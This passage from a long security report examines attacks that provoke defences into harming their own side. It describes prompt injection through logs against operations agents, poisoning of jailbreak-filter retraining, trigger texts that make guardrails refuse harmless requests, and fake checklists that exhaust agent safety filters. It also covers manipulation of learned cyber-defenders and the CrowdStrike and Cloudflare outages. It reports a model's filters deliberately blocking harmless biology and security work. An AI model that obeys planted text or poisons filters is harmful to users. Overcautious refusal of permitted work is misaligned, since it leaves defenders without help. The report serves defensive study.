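The test was rather narrow, though. All twelve tasks involved either a missing database user or a wrong network port, and neither fault depends on what visitors type. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time even without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not have revealed any loss in performance from adding it.

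Removing visitors' text should hinder diagnosis more when the text causes the fault. If the shop crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, the agent would see that User#12, User#31 and User#40 had all crashed it, but not what their names had in common.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI agents that investigate break-ins, which seems likely because those agents read the same kinds of records. The remedy of hiding request text from the agent probably suits security work less well. That text is often the best evidence that someone is trying to break in, and an agent that cannot read it would have to rely on another program to examine it.

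### An attacker who plants no text

AIOpsShield hides the text that visitors write, but the agent still needs to know about errors, full memory and slowdowns, all of which an attacker can cause. So AIOpsShield would not stop an attacker who causes a real fault without planting any text. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this case, and they claim protection only against planted text.

Their experiment with direct orders does give a hint of what might happen. In the 43% of runs where the agent ignored the order, it still proposed a fix, usually for the errors that the attacker had caused. So even when the text had no influence, the attacker's requests led the agent to propose changes to an application that was working properly. The researchers did not assess whether those changes would have done any harm.

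An attacker who can't put text in the logs has much less control over the result. To get the AI to install MySQL 5.5, the attacker would have to stage a fault for which that downgrade looks like the natural fix, which is difficult from outside the system. Disruption is easier to provoke because common fixes are easy to predict.

Suppose an agent restarts the shop's payment service whenever more than 100 requests fail within a minute, and a restart takes two minutes. An attacker who sends 101 bad requests every ten minutes keeps the service offline for 12 minutes of every hour. An ordinary laptop can easily send the roughly 600 requests an hour this takes, and the attacker doesn't have to forge any telemetry.

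A better agent would notice that the failed requests were all for pages that never existed, and leave the service alone. The attacker could instead send valid requests, such as searches that take a lot of computing power. If these slow the shop down for everyone, the fault is real and the agent has to respond. It might rent more servers, which costs the owner money, or limit searches, which affects customers. Even an agent that understands the situation correctly can choose a response that does more harm than the slow searches did.

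### Defenders that learn by trial and error

Some automatic defenders do not read text. *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes agents built on language models from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which try different actions on a network, usually a simulated one, and receive a numerical reward for good results. This training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, but people find it hard to see why a policy leads to a particular action. Its input may be only numbers, such as how many files each machine has copied. An attacker cannot persuade such a defender with a false explanation, but can change those numbers by copying files.

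Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, and the National Security Agency studied this kind of manipulation in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021). Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker could directly alter the data a defender learns from. Molina-Markham and colleagues considered this unrealistic for network defence because encryption and similar measures can protect logs and traffic. They thought an attacker would more likely use a few compromised machines to do ordinary-looking things that mislead the defender.

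They described the attacker's problem mathematically. The defender's policy is π(a | o; θ), the probability that it takes action a after observing o. The numbers θ change as it learns. The attacker looks for misleading observations ô that will shift the policy so as to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ r̂ₜ].

Here r̂ₜ is the attacker's gain at step t, and γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, that makes later gains count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen. The attacker then has to find the actions most likely to produce ô. If the best ô shows a mail server copying many files, the attacker could use a compromised mail server to copy files.

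The researchers studied a simpler question in a simulated network of ten machines, where an intruder tried to steal a valuable file. The defender saw how often each machine transferred files, opened connections or reported failures. The defender could isolate a machine or move it into a decoy network that held a fake copy of the file. It earned the most reward for trapping the intruder in the decoy network and lost reward for isolating or moving a machine that was behaving normally.

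Against an intruder who used only known methods, the best version of the defender learned to let the intruder steal the fake file. The researchers then trained a defender with the same settings against an intruder who also imitated ordinary users' actions. That intruder got the real file in most rounds, and the defender never learned a suitable policy.

That single example, on a tiny network, shows a defender failing to stop a theft rather than harming its own side. But the same mathematics covers provocation. If r̂ₜ is the attacker's gain from having a healthy server isolated, the attacker would look for observations that make the defender isolate it. Molina-Markham and colleagues did not run that experiment. Their attacker must also control machines inside the network, while an attacker who plants text in logs needs only access to a public website.

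Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025), in *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, consider an even stronger attacker, who has already compromised part of the defence. This attacker can invent or change signals such as logs and alerts to steer the defender. Their formal analysis is meant to identify which parts of the defence would give an attacker the largest advantage, so that defenders can protect those first. Such an attacker could often do damage without the defender's help, but steering the defender may allow the attacker to reach machines that only the defender controls.

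### A defender designed for manipulated telemetry

In April 2026, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad proposed a defender designed on the assumption that some of its telemetry will be false (*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). They were worried about provocation as well as evasion, and warned that ambiguous evidence could lead an automatic defence to shut down its own services.

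The attacker in this model has partly compromised the network and can distort, delay or replay some of its telemetry. The model limits the size of each distortion, the length of each delay, the share of telemetry channels the attacker controls and the share of past records the attacker has poisoned. At least one channel remains trustworthy, and the attacker cannot change the defender's own software.

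The defender first learns from past records which events normally cause which others. If a machine's network traffic jumps while no program on it is active, the defender treats the readings as suspect because they do not fit together. It also uses this causal model to decide which steps may follow one another. For example, after a first alert, it must gather evidence before declaring the threat dealt with.

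Two trained policies then evaluate each possible step. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that the evidence doesn't justify and requiring more evidence when the situation is unclear. If their evaluations differ greatly, or if a score for the quality of the evidence and explanation is too low, the system passes the decision to a person.

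Zhang and colleagues tested the design on CICIoT2023, a public collection of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. The design wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, while three existing attack detectors wrongly flagged between 8.4% and 11.2%. It also caught 96.1% of attacks, slightly more than the 94.1% caught by the best of the three. Without the cautious policy, the false positive rate rose to 21.2%, and without the causal model it rose to 59.4%.

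These results show that the parts of the design work together on ordinary test data, but they are not good evidence that it withstands manipulation. Zhang and colleagues describe no altered telemetry in their test setup, although one chart's caption refers to it. They also acknowledge that results from one laboratory dataset do not show that the design is ready for use.

Even the low rate of false positives would be a problem on a real network, where harmless events far outnumber attacks. The published scores imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. If only 100 out of 100,000 events were attacks, the defender would flag 96 of them along with about 1,800 harmless events. The evidence-gathering steps would then have to prevent many needless responses.

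Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much manipulation can increase the rate of needless disruptive actions:

rate under manipulation ≤ normal rate + d.

The total variation distance, d, is the largest change the manipulation makes to the probability of any event in harmless telemetry. It lies between 0 and 1. If the normal rate is 1.8% and d is 0.05, the rate under manipulation is at most 6.8%.

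But d can be large even when each distortion is small. Suppose a sensor always reports whole numbers, and the attacker adds 0.001 to every reading. The probability of a reading that isn't a whole number goes from 0 to 1, so d is 1 and the formula does not rule out the defender being wrong every time. A real defender might well ignore such a small change, but the proof does not guarantee it.

The causal model is also better suited to catching altered readings than staged faults. When an outsider overloads a shop with computationally heavy searches, the traffic, program activity and slow responses are all real and are related as the model predicts. The defender would depend on its cautious policy and, in doubtful cases, on a person. An attacker could stage many doubtful cases to use up that person's time. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related cases and delaying the less risky ones,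 which would help as long as the attacker cannot make a staged fault look urgent.

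## Filters on AI models that learn from each new attack

Some companies retrain a defence after each new kind of attack, which lets attackers influence what it learns. The best-documented examples are filters on AI models such as chatbots. These filters, also called classifiers or guardrails, are usually smaller AI models that label text as safe or unsafe. An input filter checks each request before the main model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer. When a filter labels something unsafe, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

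Companies use these filters because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a harmful request so that a model answers it despite its training to refuse.

### What filters block by mistake

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier set of filters from Anthropic refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computing power, which limited its practical use. At ten million requests a day, 0.38% comes to 38,000 refusals.

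Anthropic has since accepted far more refusals in some subjects. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, though the question later worked normally (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

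Anthropic also gave Fable 5's computer security filters a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company expects this to block some harmless work, and it counts analysing logs and responding to break-ins as harmless. The filters can therefore leave defenders without help during an attack.

No attacker provoked these false positives, and Anthropic knowingly accepted them. The earlier rule for acting recommends blocking on weak suspicion when a block might prevent an enormous loss. But an attacker could exploit this policy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adjusted its filters to new threats, so anyone who can invent a new threat may be able to cause more refusals.

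### Rapid response

Attackers have often broken new jailbreak defences within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore suggested reacting quickly to each new jailbreak instead of trying to build a filter that withstands all of them.

The method starts when someone notices a successful jailbreak, perhaps by checking the model's answers afterwards. A second AI model reads the example, summarises how it works and writes variants that apply the same technique to other harmful requests. The company then retrains its filter on these variants together with harmless requests. The retrained filter should recognise the technique in general, not just the original example.

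Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak techniques and three AI models, making about 1,000 attempts to write variants for each technique. After seeing one example of each technique, the best version reduced the success rate of further jailbreak attempts by 99.6% (more than 240-fold), and that of altered versions of the techniques by 93.6% (more than 15-fold). The average success rate across both tests was about 1.3% with the generated variants and 12% without them.

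Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the researchers had adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before. They also took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of chats, which they acknowledged probably helped. Even with a low average refusal rate, a filter could refuse every question about a rare topic, because those refusals would have almost no effect on the total.

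The retrained filter is a response synthesized from material the attacker supplies. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it, but left that question to future research.

### How companies retrain their filters

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break the company's filters. Anthropic trained a filter on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

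On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably fix this by adding harmless biology to the training data. The company also pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 to report jailbreaks that work across many questions. This is a sensible way to learn about attacks, but it lets strangers supply the attack examples.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a "rapid response loop" for the agent in its Atlas browser. The company's own automated attacker generates the attacks, and ITPro reported that OpenAI retrains the agent on those it currently fails to resist. This gives outsiders much less chance to influence the training, but OpenAI may also be slower to learn about techniques its attacker doesn't find.

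The Chinese company Sangfor has automated most of the work of updating its filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been Sangfor's main update method since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and provide at least 30 examples, some of which come from customers and public forums. AI agents then write about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the filter.

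An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

Sangfor's agents write as many harmless samples as harmful ones. If the new threat is a harmful subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless samples are legitimate requests on the same subject, such as for advice on avoiding gambling. This trains the filter to consider the user's intent as well as the topic.

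### Poisoning the training examples

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker could make a retrained filter refuse harmless requests. The attacker submits a working jailbreak, so it passes the company's check, and hides in it an instruction for the AI model that writes variants of each jailbreak. That model then writes harmless requests of a kind the attacker has chosen, such as questions about law, instead of variants. The company's system labels them all as jailbreaks and trains the filter on them.

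This works much like an allergy attack on a worm filter, except that the attacker uses planted instructions to hijack one part of the defence. The filter learns from false examples that legal questions are dangerous, but does not itself follow any instructions.

The researchers retrained the filter on about 3,000 samples produced from 900 jailbreak reports, plus 3,000 harmless requests. Poisoning 18 of the reports affected up to 60 samples, or 1% of the total. They then measured how many harmless requests of the chosen kind the retrained filter refused.

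| Target | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Requests in JSON, a common data format | 100% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High school biology | 47% |

Filters retrained without poisoned reports refused almost none of these. The attacks that targeted a subject were also fairly precise, since the poisoned filters refused an average of only 4.7% of questions on other subjects. Another attack made the filter refuse at least 95% of requests that mentioned ChatGPT, but at most 19% of those that mentioned its rival Claude. A company could use such an attack against a competitor.

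An attacker could also get the filter to block harmless requests in general, though the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the training data poisoned, but only 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. Rates this high would make the filter unusable, and the company might then loosen it and let more real jailbreaks through.

Narrow attacks are harder to notice. If one ordinary request in 5,000 concerns the target, a test on 1,000 ordinary requests has about an 82% chance of including none about it, since (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82. A company would have a better chance of noticing the attack if it tested many subjects separately.

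Huang and colleagues provoked these responses in a laboratory, not in a company's live system. They used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused the task. They tried most of their attacks on one filter, Meta's Llama Guard 4. Before publishing, they told the companies they thought might be affected.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, another AI model screened the jailbreak reports. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. At that rate, an attacker would need about 175 attempts to get 18 reports through, which somebody might notice. In the second, a model trained to ignore planted instructions wrote the variants. This cut refusals of law questions from 98% to zero. Huang and colleagues expect stronger attacks to get around this defence, because their tests used fixed, handwritten instructions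 and other researchers have already broken the same model's protection.

A more direct defence would be to check that each variant is harmful before training on it. Sangfor's system does this for every sample, mainly to catch mistakes by its own agents. The check should reject an ordinary law question labelled as a jailbreak, though an attacker could try to produce borderline samples that are harder to judge.

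### Making a filter refuse one user's requests

An attacker can also cause false positives without retraining the filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short pieces of text that make a filter refuse any harmless request containing them. The attacker has to get this text into the victim's requests, for example by breaking into the victim's software or offering a tampered template that the software adds to every request.

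With full access to the inner workings of Llama Guard 3, the researchers found texts of about 30 characters that blocked over 97% of harmless requests. When the researchers could only send requests and read the replies, their texts blocked between 51% and 87%, depending on where they were placed. The same approach blocked 16% to 53% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 12% to 16% of those to GPT-4o. Texts designed for Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o.

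Zhang, Xiong and Mao also tried retraining the main model on false refusals, which assumes the attacker has access to its training. After retraining on 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests when each contained a trigger phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

These results show that some filters are easy to set off, but the attack requires a lot of access. Someone who can change a victim's software could often stop it from working altogether. The researchers reply that unexplained refusals are harder to trace, which seems right. The two defences they tested against the inserted texts did more harm than good. The filter still refused at least 40% of harmless requests under attack, and now caught fewer than 30% of harmful ones.

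### Exhausting the filters that guard AI agents

Filters on AI agents often use a language model to check each action, such as clicking a button or running a command, before the agent takes it. The model reads what the agent has seen, writes an analysis of the risks and decides whether to allow the action. The agent has to wait for this decision.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that outsiders can make this analysis extremely long. The attacker puts text on a web page or in a file that an agent may later read. The text resembles an extension of the filter's safety checklist, so the filter works through all of it. Filters mostly ignored the unrelated puzzles that earlier attacks used to distract AI models, and the best of six such attacks made the analysis only 1.2 times as long.

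The researchers designed their texts using one small, freely available filter. The texts made the analysis 13 to 63 times longer across eight models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attacker did not need to know which filter the victim used.

Zhou and colleagues then tried the attack on complete agents. In a system of several cooperating agents, the slowest check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual. On average, checks under that type of attack took about eight times as long as usual. When several agents shared one filter, an attack on one agent made the others wait about two minutes and reduced the whole system's output by 23%.

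On a test shopping site, the attack raised the average check time from 1.3 seconds to 35. The agent completed five of ten tasks without an attack and four with one, so the attack mostly wasted time and computing power. A 30-second limit on each check would reduce that waste, but the defender would then have to decide whether to block or allow actions whose checks hadn't finished. When the system blocked them, the agent completed only three tasks. When it allowed them, the agent completed six, but submitted a payment that the filter had not finished checking. Ten tasks are too few to measure these differences precisely.

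The result for desktop agents is weaker because the filter normally stops after a short answer, and the researchers forced it to continue. An attacker who can only plant text presumably couldn't do that.

An existing detector for planted instructions missed the texts completely, probably because they look like ordinary safety analysis. Zhou and colleagues argued that more capable filters would do worse because they follow the false checklist more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the shopping test, the same text made GPT-4o-mini write 39 times as much, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only 4.5 times as much. The researchers called for filters with a fixed limit on resource use and suggested training them to ignore such checklists.

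### Which harm retraining makes worse

Retraining mainly increases the risk of refusing innocent users. In the 2024 attack, a victim could recover by removing the added text, but a poisoned filter refuses everyone who asks about the target until the company notices. Sangfor trains each version of its filter from the previous one and uses the old version to decide which samples are difficult, so an undetected error could carry over into the next version.

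Automatic retraining may make it harder to exhaust a company's staff. If an attacker invented five convincing new techniques a month, Sangfor's staff would spend about ten hours on them, compared with 200 to 450 hours under the old process. But part of the reduction comes from people reading fewer of the training samples, which makes poisoning easier to miss.

Retraining in response to an attack on resources could also make a filter refuse harmless text. A company might respond to the long safety checklists by training a fast filter to reject similar text before the slower one reads it. Real security policies look much like those checklists, so the fast filter might block them too, which could stop a coding agent from reading its own project's security rules. Nobody seems to have tested this. Including real security policies among the harmless training samples would probably reduce the risk,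 just as Sangfor includes harmless requests about gambling.

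## Emergency fixes that caused the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the Cloudflare outage of December 2025 were autoimmune failures. In each case, a security company released a faulty change while protecting its customers from real attacks, and the change cut those customers off. No attacker provoked either outage, but both show how the urgency of a real threat can lead a defender to bypass its own checks.

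Only Cloudflare was dealing with an emergency at the time. CrowdStrike released its update "as part of regular operations", according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). But the company used a delivery method designed for speed, which skipped tests that it applied to slower changes.

### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of a break-in. On Windows machines, part of Falcon's "sensor" runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect programs starting and files changing. A fault there can crash the whole machine.

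New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including a Microsoft certification programme. CrowdStrike sends detection rules separately, in small data files, so that it can react to new attack techniques without changing the sensor's code.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting new attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in this rule type. The rule type's definition let each rule set conditions on 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

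The mismatch did no harm for five months because every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which set a condition on that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a pipe, the sensor read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed. Restarting often didn't help, because the sensor starts early and loaded the same file again.

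The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update had crashed millions of Windows devices. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million at the time. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

### Why CrowdStrike's checks passed the rule

CrowdStrike checked the rule with a program called the Content Validator, which passed it because the rule and the definition of its rule type both had 21 fields. The validator relied on the definition without comparing it with the sensor's code, so it missed the mismatch between them.

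The developers had also run 12 automated test cases on the new rule type, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. This makes q zero in the earlier testing formula, so repeating those cases any number of times would not have found the fault. A single test with a non-wildcard condition in that field would have found it.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type with one sample rule, but did not run each later rule on a sensor before releasing it. In its preliminary review, reprinted by Intelligent Tech Channels, the company said it had relied on the original testing, the validator and the success of earlier rules. But none of those earlier rules had used the 21st field, so their success did not show that a rule using it would work.

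Finally, CrowdStrike did not roll out rules in stages, so this one kept going out to other customers while the first machines crashed. Sending it to a small first batch would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because ordinary work on a Windows machine could trigger it without any special input from an attacker.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every new rule and releasing rules in stages, first to a small group and then to larger ones, with a pause after each stage to look for problems. It gave customers more control over when and where they receive rules, and two outside firms began reviewing the sensor's code. By 6 August, 18 days after the outage, the company reported that the new test procedures and release stages were in place, so the missing checks can't have been very hard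 to add.

### Cloudflare and the React flaw

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, passing traffic along and blocking harmful requests. In early December 2025, the company was protecting its customers from a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let an outsider run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. TechInformed reported that the React team had given it the highest possible severity score, 10.0.

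Cloudflare's first response went well. Its *WAF Release* (2025), a notice dated 3 December, shows that a firewall rule to block attacks on the flaw had gone live on 2 December. The outage came on 5 December, when the company was extending this protection.

The firewall holds part of each request in memory while it checks for an attack. It held at most 128 kilobytes, but websites built with Next.js, which is often used with React, accept requests of up to 1 megabyte by default. An attack placed late in a long request might therefore have escaped inspection. Cloudflare's engineers began raising the firewall's limit to 1 megabyte, using a system that releases changes gradually (Cloudflare, 2025).

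During this rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so they decided to turn it off. They made this change through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

The engineers used an emergency off-switch for malfunctioning rules. They followed the written procedure, and Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run another set of rules. The firewall correctly skipped that second set, but a mistake that had been in the code for years made it try to read the results anyway. There were none, so the program failed and visitors got an error instead of the website.

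| Time on 5 December (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The second change goes out and errors begin |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts go off and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers begin reversing the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and almost every request to their sites failed for roughly 25 minutes. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai reported outages. The error affected only customers who were on Cloudflare's older software and used its managed firewall rules. Those rules included the new React rule, so the customers who lost service were already protected against the flaw.

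The outage came from a risk that did little to protect people from React attacks. The blocking rule could prevent very large losses, and the bigger memory limit could probably prevent substantial ones, so both were worth some risk. But turning off the test tool within seconds instead of hours prevented almost no loss. At worst, a slower shutdown would have delayed the larger limit a little, with the blocking rule already in place. The engineers seem to have made a routine change at emergency speed, probably because the fast system was the usual way to make it.

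### The outage of November 2025

Cloudflare already knew that its fast system was dangerous. On 18 November, its network had failed for about two hours and ten minutes after a faulty file spread to all its servers. The file belonged to Bot Management, which uses machine learning to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare updates the file constantly because bot operators keep changing their methods.

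Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in a review quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) that a change to a database's permissions triggered the outage. The database then wrote duplicate entries to a file, which doubled in size, and the software that read the file failed. Cloudflare was not responding to any particular emergency that day, but, as at CrowdStrike, the need to keep up with attackers had shaped its delivery system long before the outage.

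According to Prince's review, quoted in *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*, Cloudflare staff first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a network with traffic. They had mistaken damage from their own defence for an attack. An automatic defender that made the same mistake might respond with more countermeasures.

Cloudflare's access controls also slowed the repair in both outages by keeping some staff from the tools they needed. In November, the failure disabled Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. Customers had to pass that test to log in to their control panel, so many could not change their settings during the outage.

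Other customers bypassed Cloudflare, which left their websites without its filtering. Krebs on Security published questions for such companies, including who had approved the emergency routing changes and whether any new services set up "just for now" were still running. One defender's failure can push its customers into hasty changes that leave them open to attack, and attackers can exploit those changes even if they did not cause the outage.

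### What Cloudflare promised and delivered

After its November outage, Cloudflare planned to release settings gradually, but the new system was not finished when the second outage happened on 5 December. Cloudflare thought the system would have helped to prevent that outage. It then froze changes to its network, and on 19 December it published a plan, *Code Orange* (2025), with a deadline at the end of March 2026.

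According to the plan, Cloudflare releases new software first to its own employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with non-paying ones. If an error appears, the system automatically reverses the release. Changes to settings went through none of these stages, although a bad setting could stop the network as completely as bad software. Cloudflare conceded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

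Cloudflare's repair programme caused another outage on 20 February 2026. The company was automating a risky manual procedure for customers who bring their own internet addresses. The new software was supposed to query a database for the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explained that the software left one setting blank, so the database returned every block and the software began deleting them all.

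An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of the total. The other customers kept their service only because the program worked through the list piece by piece. Cloudflare finished restoring everything six hours and seven minutes after the outage began. It promised a "circuit breaker" that would halt any process withdrawing addresses too quickly or too widely.

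On 1 May, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme in April, slightly late. The programme's main product is Snapstone, which releases changes to settings in stages, monitors their effects and reverses the changes if necessary. More than 200 staff had practised emergency access in a drill on 7 April. AI reviewers now check all code against written rules and request extra human review when the code departs from them. Cloudflare did not mention the circuit breaker in the announcement.

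All of this comes from Cloudflare, which has an interest in reassuring its customers. The company also wrote that its own settings no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some still do. A few exceptions may be sensible because some attacks need a response within seconds, but an attacker trying to provoke a harmful countermeasure would want to know which changes still reach the whole network instantly.

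Cloudflare also changed how its systems handle failures. If new settings are unreadable, its servers should keep using the last version that worked. If there is none, some services now "fail open", letting traffic through without the broken check. This would have kept websites available on 5 December, but possibly without their firewall rules, in a week when a flaw in React gave attackers a good reason to target them. An attacker who could deliberately break a check that fails open could bypass it. Cloudflare decides case by case whether to fail open or block traffic.

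### Patches for flaws that AI found

By late 2026, the pressure came as much from the number of emergencies as from any single one. AI models were finding software flaws much faster than people had. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

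More fixes can cause more outages even if each fix is as reliable as before. If one fix in 1,000 causes an outage, the chance of at least one outage in a month with 60 fixes is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. With 1,200 fixes, it is about 70%. The real figures would differ because Microsoft bundles many fixes together and no customer uses all its products, but the risk still rises with the number of fixes. The quality of each fix may also fall. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

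In mid-November, several large American organisations had outages within a week. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a report in The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had privately told members of Congress that hurried patching of flaws found by AI had caused the outages. The report relied on three unnamed people.

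The public evidence is best for the NSA, whose internal classified network went offline on 17 November. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the outage to work on patching PHP, software that runs many websites. Tucker and Toropin (2026) reported in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that the NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance". Both explanations could be true, since maintenance often includes patching.

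The evidence for the other outages is weaker. According to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026), the bank said it had a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises. A patch might have introduced that bug, but the bank didn't say so. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its 12 November email outage to a hidden Windows defect that appeared as server load rose. The load rose partly because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, but the servers would normally have coped with it if not for the defect. Officials said the outages had separate causes and that they saw no sign of an attacker in any of them.

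AI found the flaws, but as far as anyone has reported, people decided what to do about them. None of this evidence shows that an AI wrote or installed a fix that caused an outage, and there does not seem to be a well-documented outage from an AI-written security fix yet.

Hurrying may not have been worthwhile for most of the flaws. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Suppose a given flaw has a 1.4% chance of being exploited while a defender tests the patch. By the earlier rule, skipping the tests is worthwhile on average only if an attack would do at least 72 times the average harm from skipping them. An attack may well be that harmful for a flaw like the one in React, but probably not for most flaws. The true chance for any one organisation during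 a few days of testing is also likely to be lower than 1.4%. But the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and publishing a patch can show attackers where to look.

### What a provoker could have controlled

An attacker can decide when an emergency begins by revealing a serious flaw or exploiting it openly. Anyone who had published the React flaw in December 2025 could have expected Cloudflare to change its firewall within days. The November outage had also shown that the company sent some changes to its whole network at once.

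The attacker would have found the rest very hard to foresee. They would have had to predict that Cloudflare would raise the memory limit, that the test tool would not support the new limit, that engineers would turn the tool off through the fast system, and that the off-switch would fail on that kind of rule. The last step depended on a bug that Cloudflare's engineers had missed for years. Even if each of the four steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have had a chance of one in 16.

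Revealing a flaw also makes it less useful to an attacker, because defenders then patch it. Someone who knew how to run code on a huge number of websites would have had much better uses for that knowledge than a small chance of causing a 25-minute outage.

CrowdStrike's mistake might, in theory, have been easier to exploit. The sensor and its earlier rules were on customers' machines, where a very skilled attacker could have reverse-engineered them and perhaps noticed the missing 21st value. That attacker could then have invented a named-pipe technique that a rule could recognise only by its 21st field, used it where CrowdStrike would see it, and waited for the company to write the rule. The attack would have depended on CrowdStrike's engineers choosing that field, and nothing suggests that anyone tried it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states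 that an attacker could not exploit the bug, and an outside review agreed, but this seems to refer to attacking the sensor directly, not to getting CrowdStrike to trigger the bug.

A provoker who doesn't care which system fails, or how, has an easier task. Such an attacker could publish many flaws at once, because 1,200 fixes are more likely than 60 to cause a failure somewhere. AI has made flaws easier to find, so the attacker could give away the less useful ones and save the best for a break-in while defenders are busy. Locasto and colleagues suggested a similar way to distract worm defences twenty years earlier. Defenders can resist the distraction by ranking flaws by how likely and how damaging an attack would be, though they will sometimes rank one wrongly.

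An AI defender might also be more predictable than Cloudflare's engineers. An attacker with access to the same AI model could test each possible emergency on it hundreds of times and pick the one that most often leads to a harmful fix. A similar model might be enough, since the misleading bug reports that Chen and colleagues wrote for one model often worked on others. But these tests would show only what the defender is likely to change. In both outages, the change caused damage by triggering an old fault in the company's own software, and the attacker would have to find such a fault separately.

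## Proposals for automatic shields that protect whole societies

Some people have proposed automatic defences that would cover a country's networks, or even all life on Earth. A harmful countermeasure at that scale might leave people no way to recover, whereas CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could repair their mistakes because their engineers still had working computers and older settings to restore. No such shield has been reported in service, so the debate is based mostly on designs and arguments.

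### Drexler's active shields

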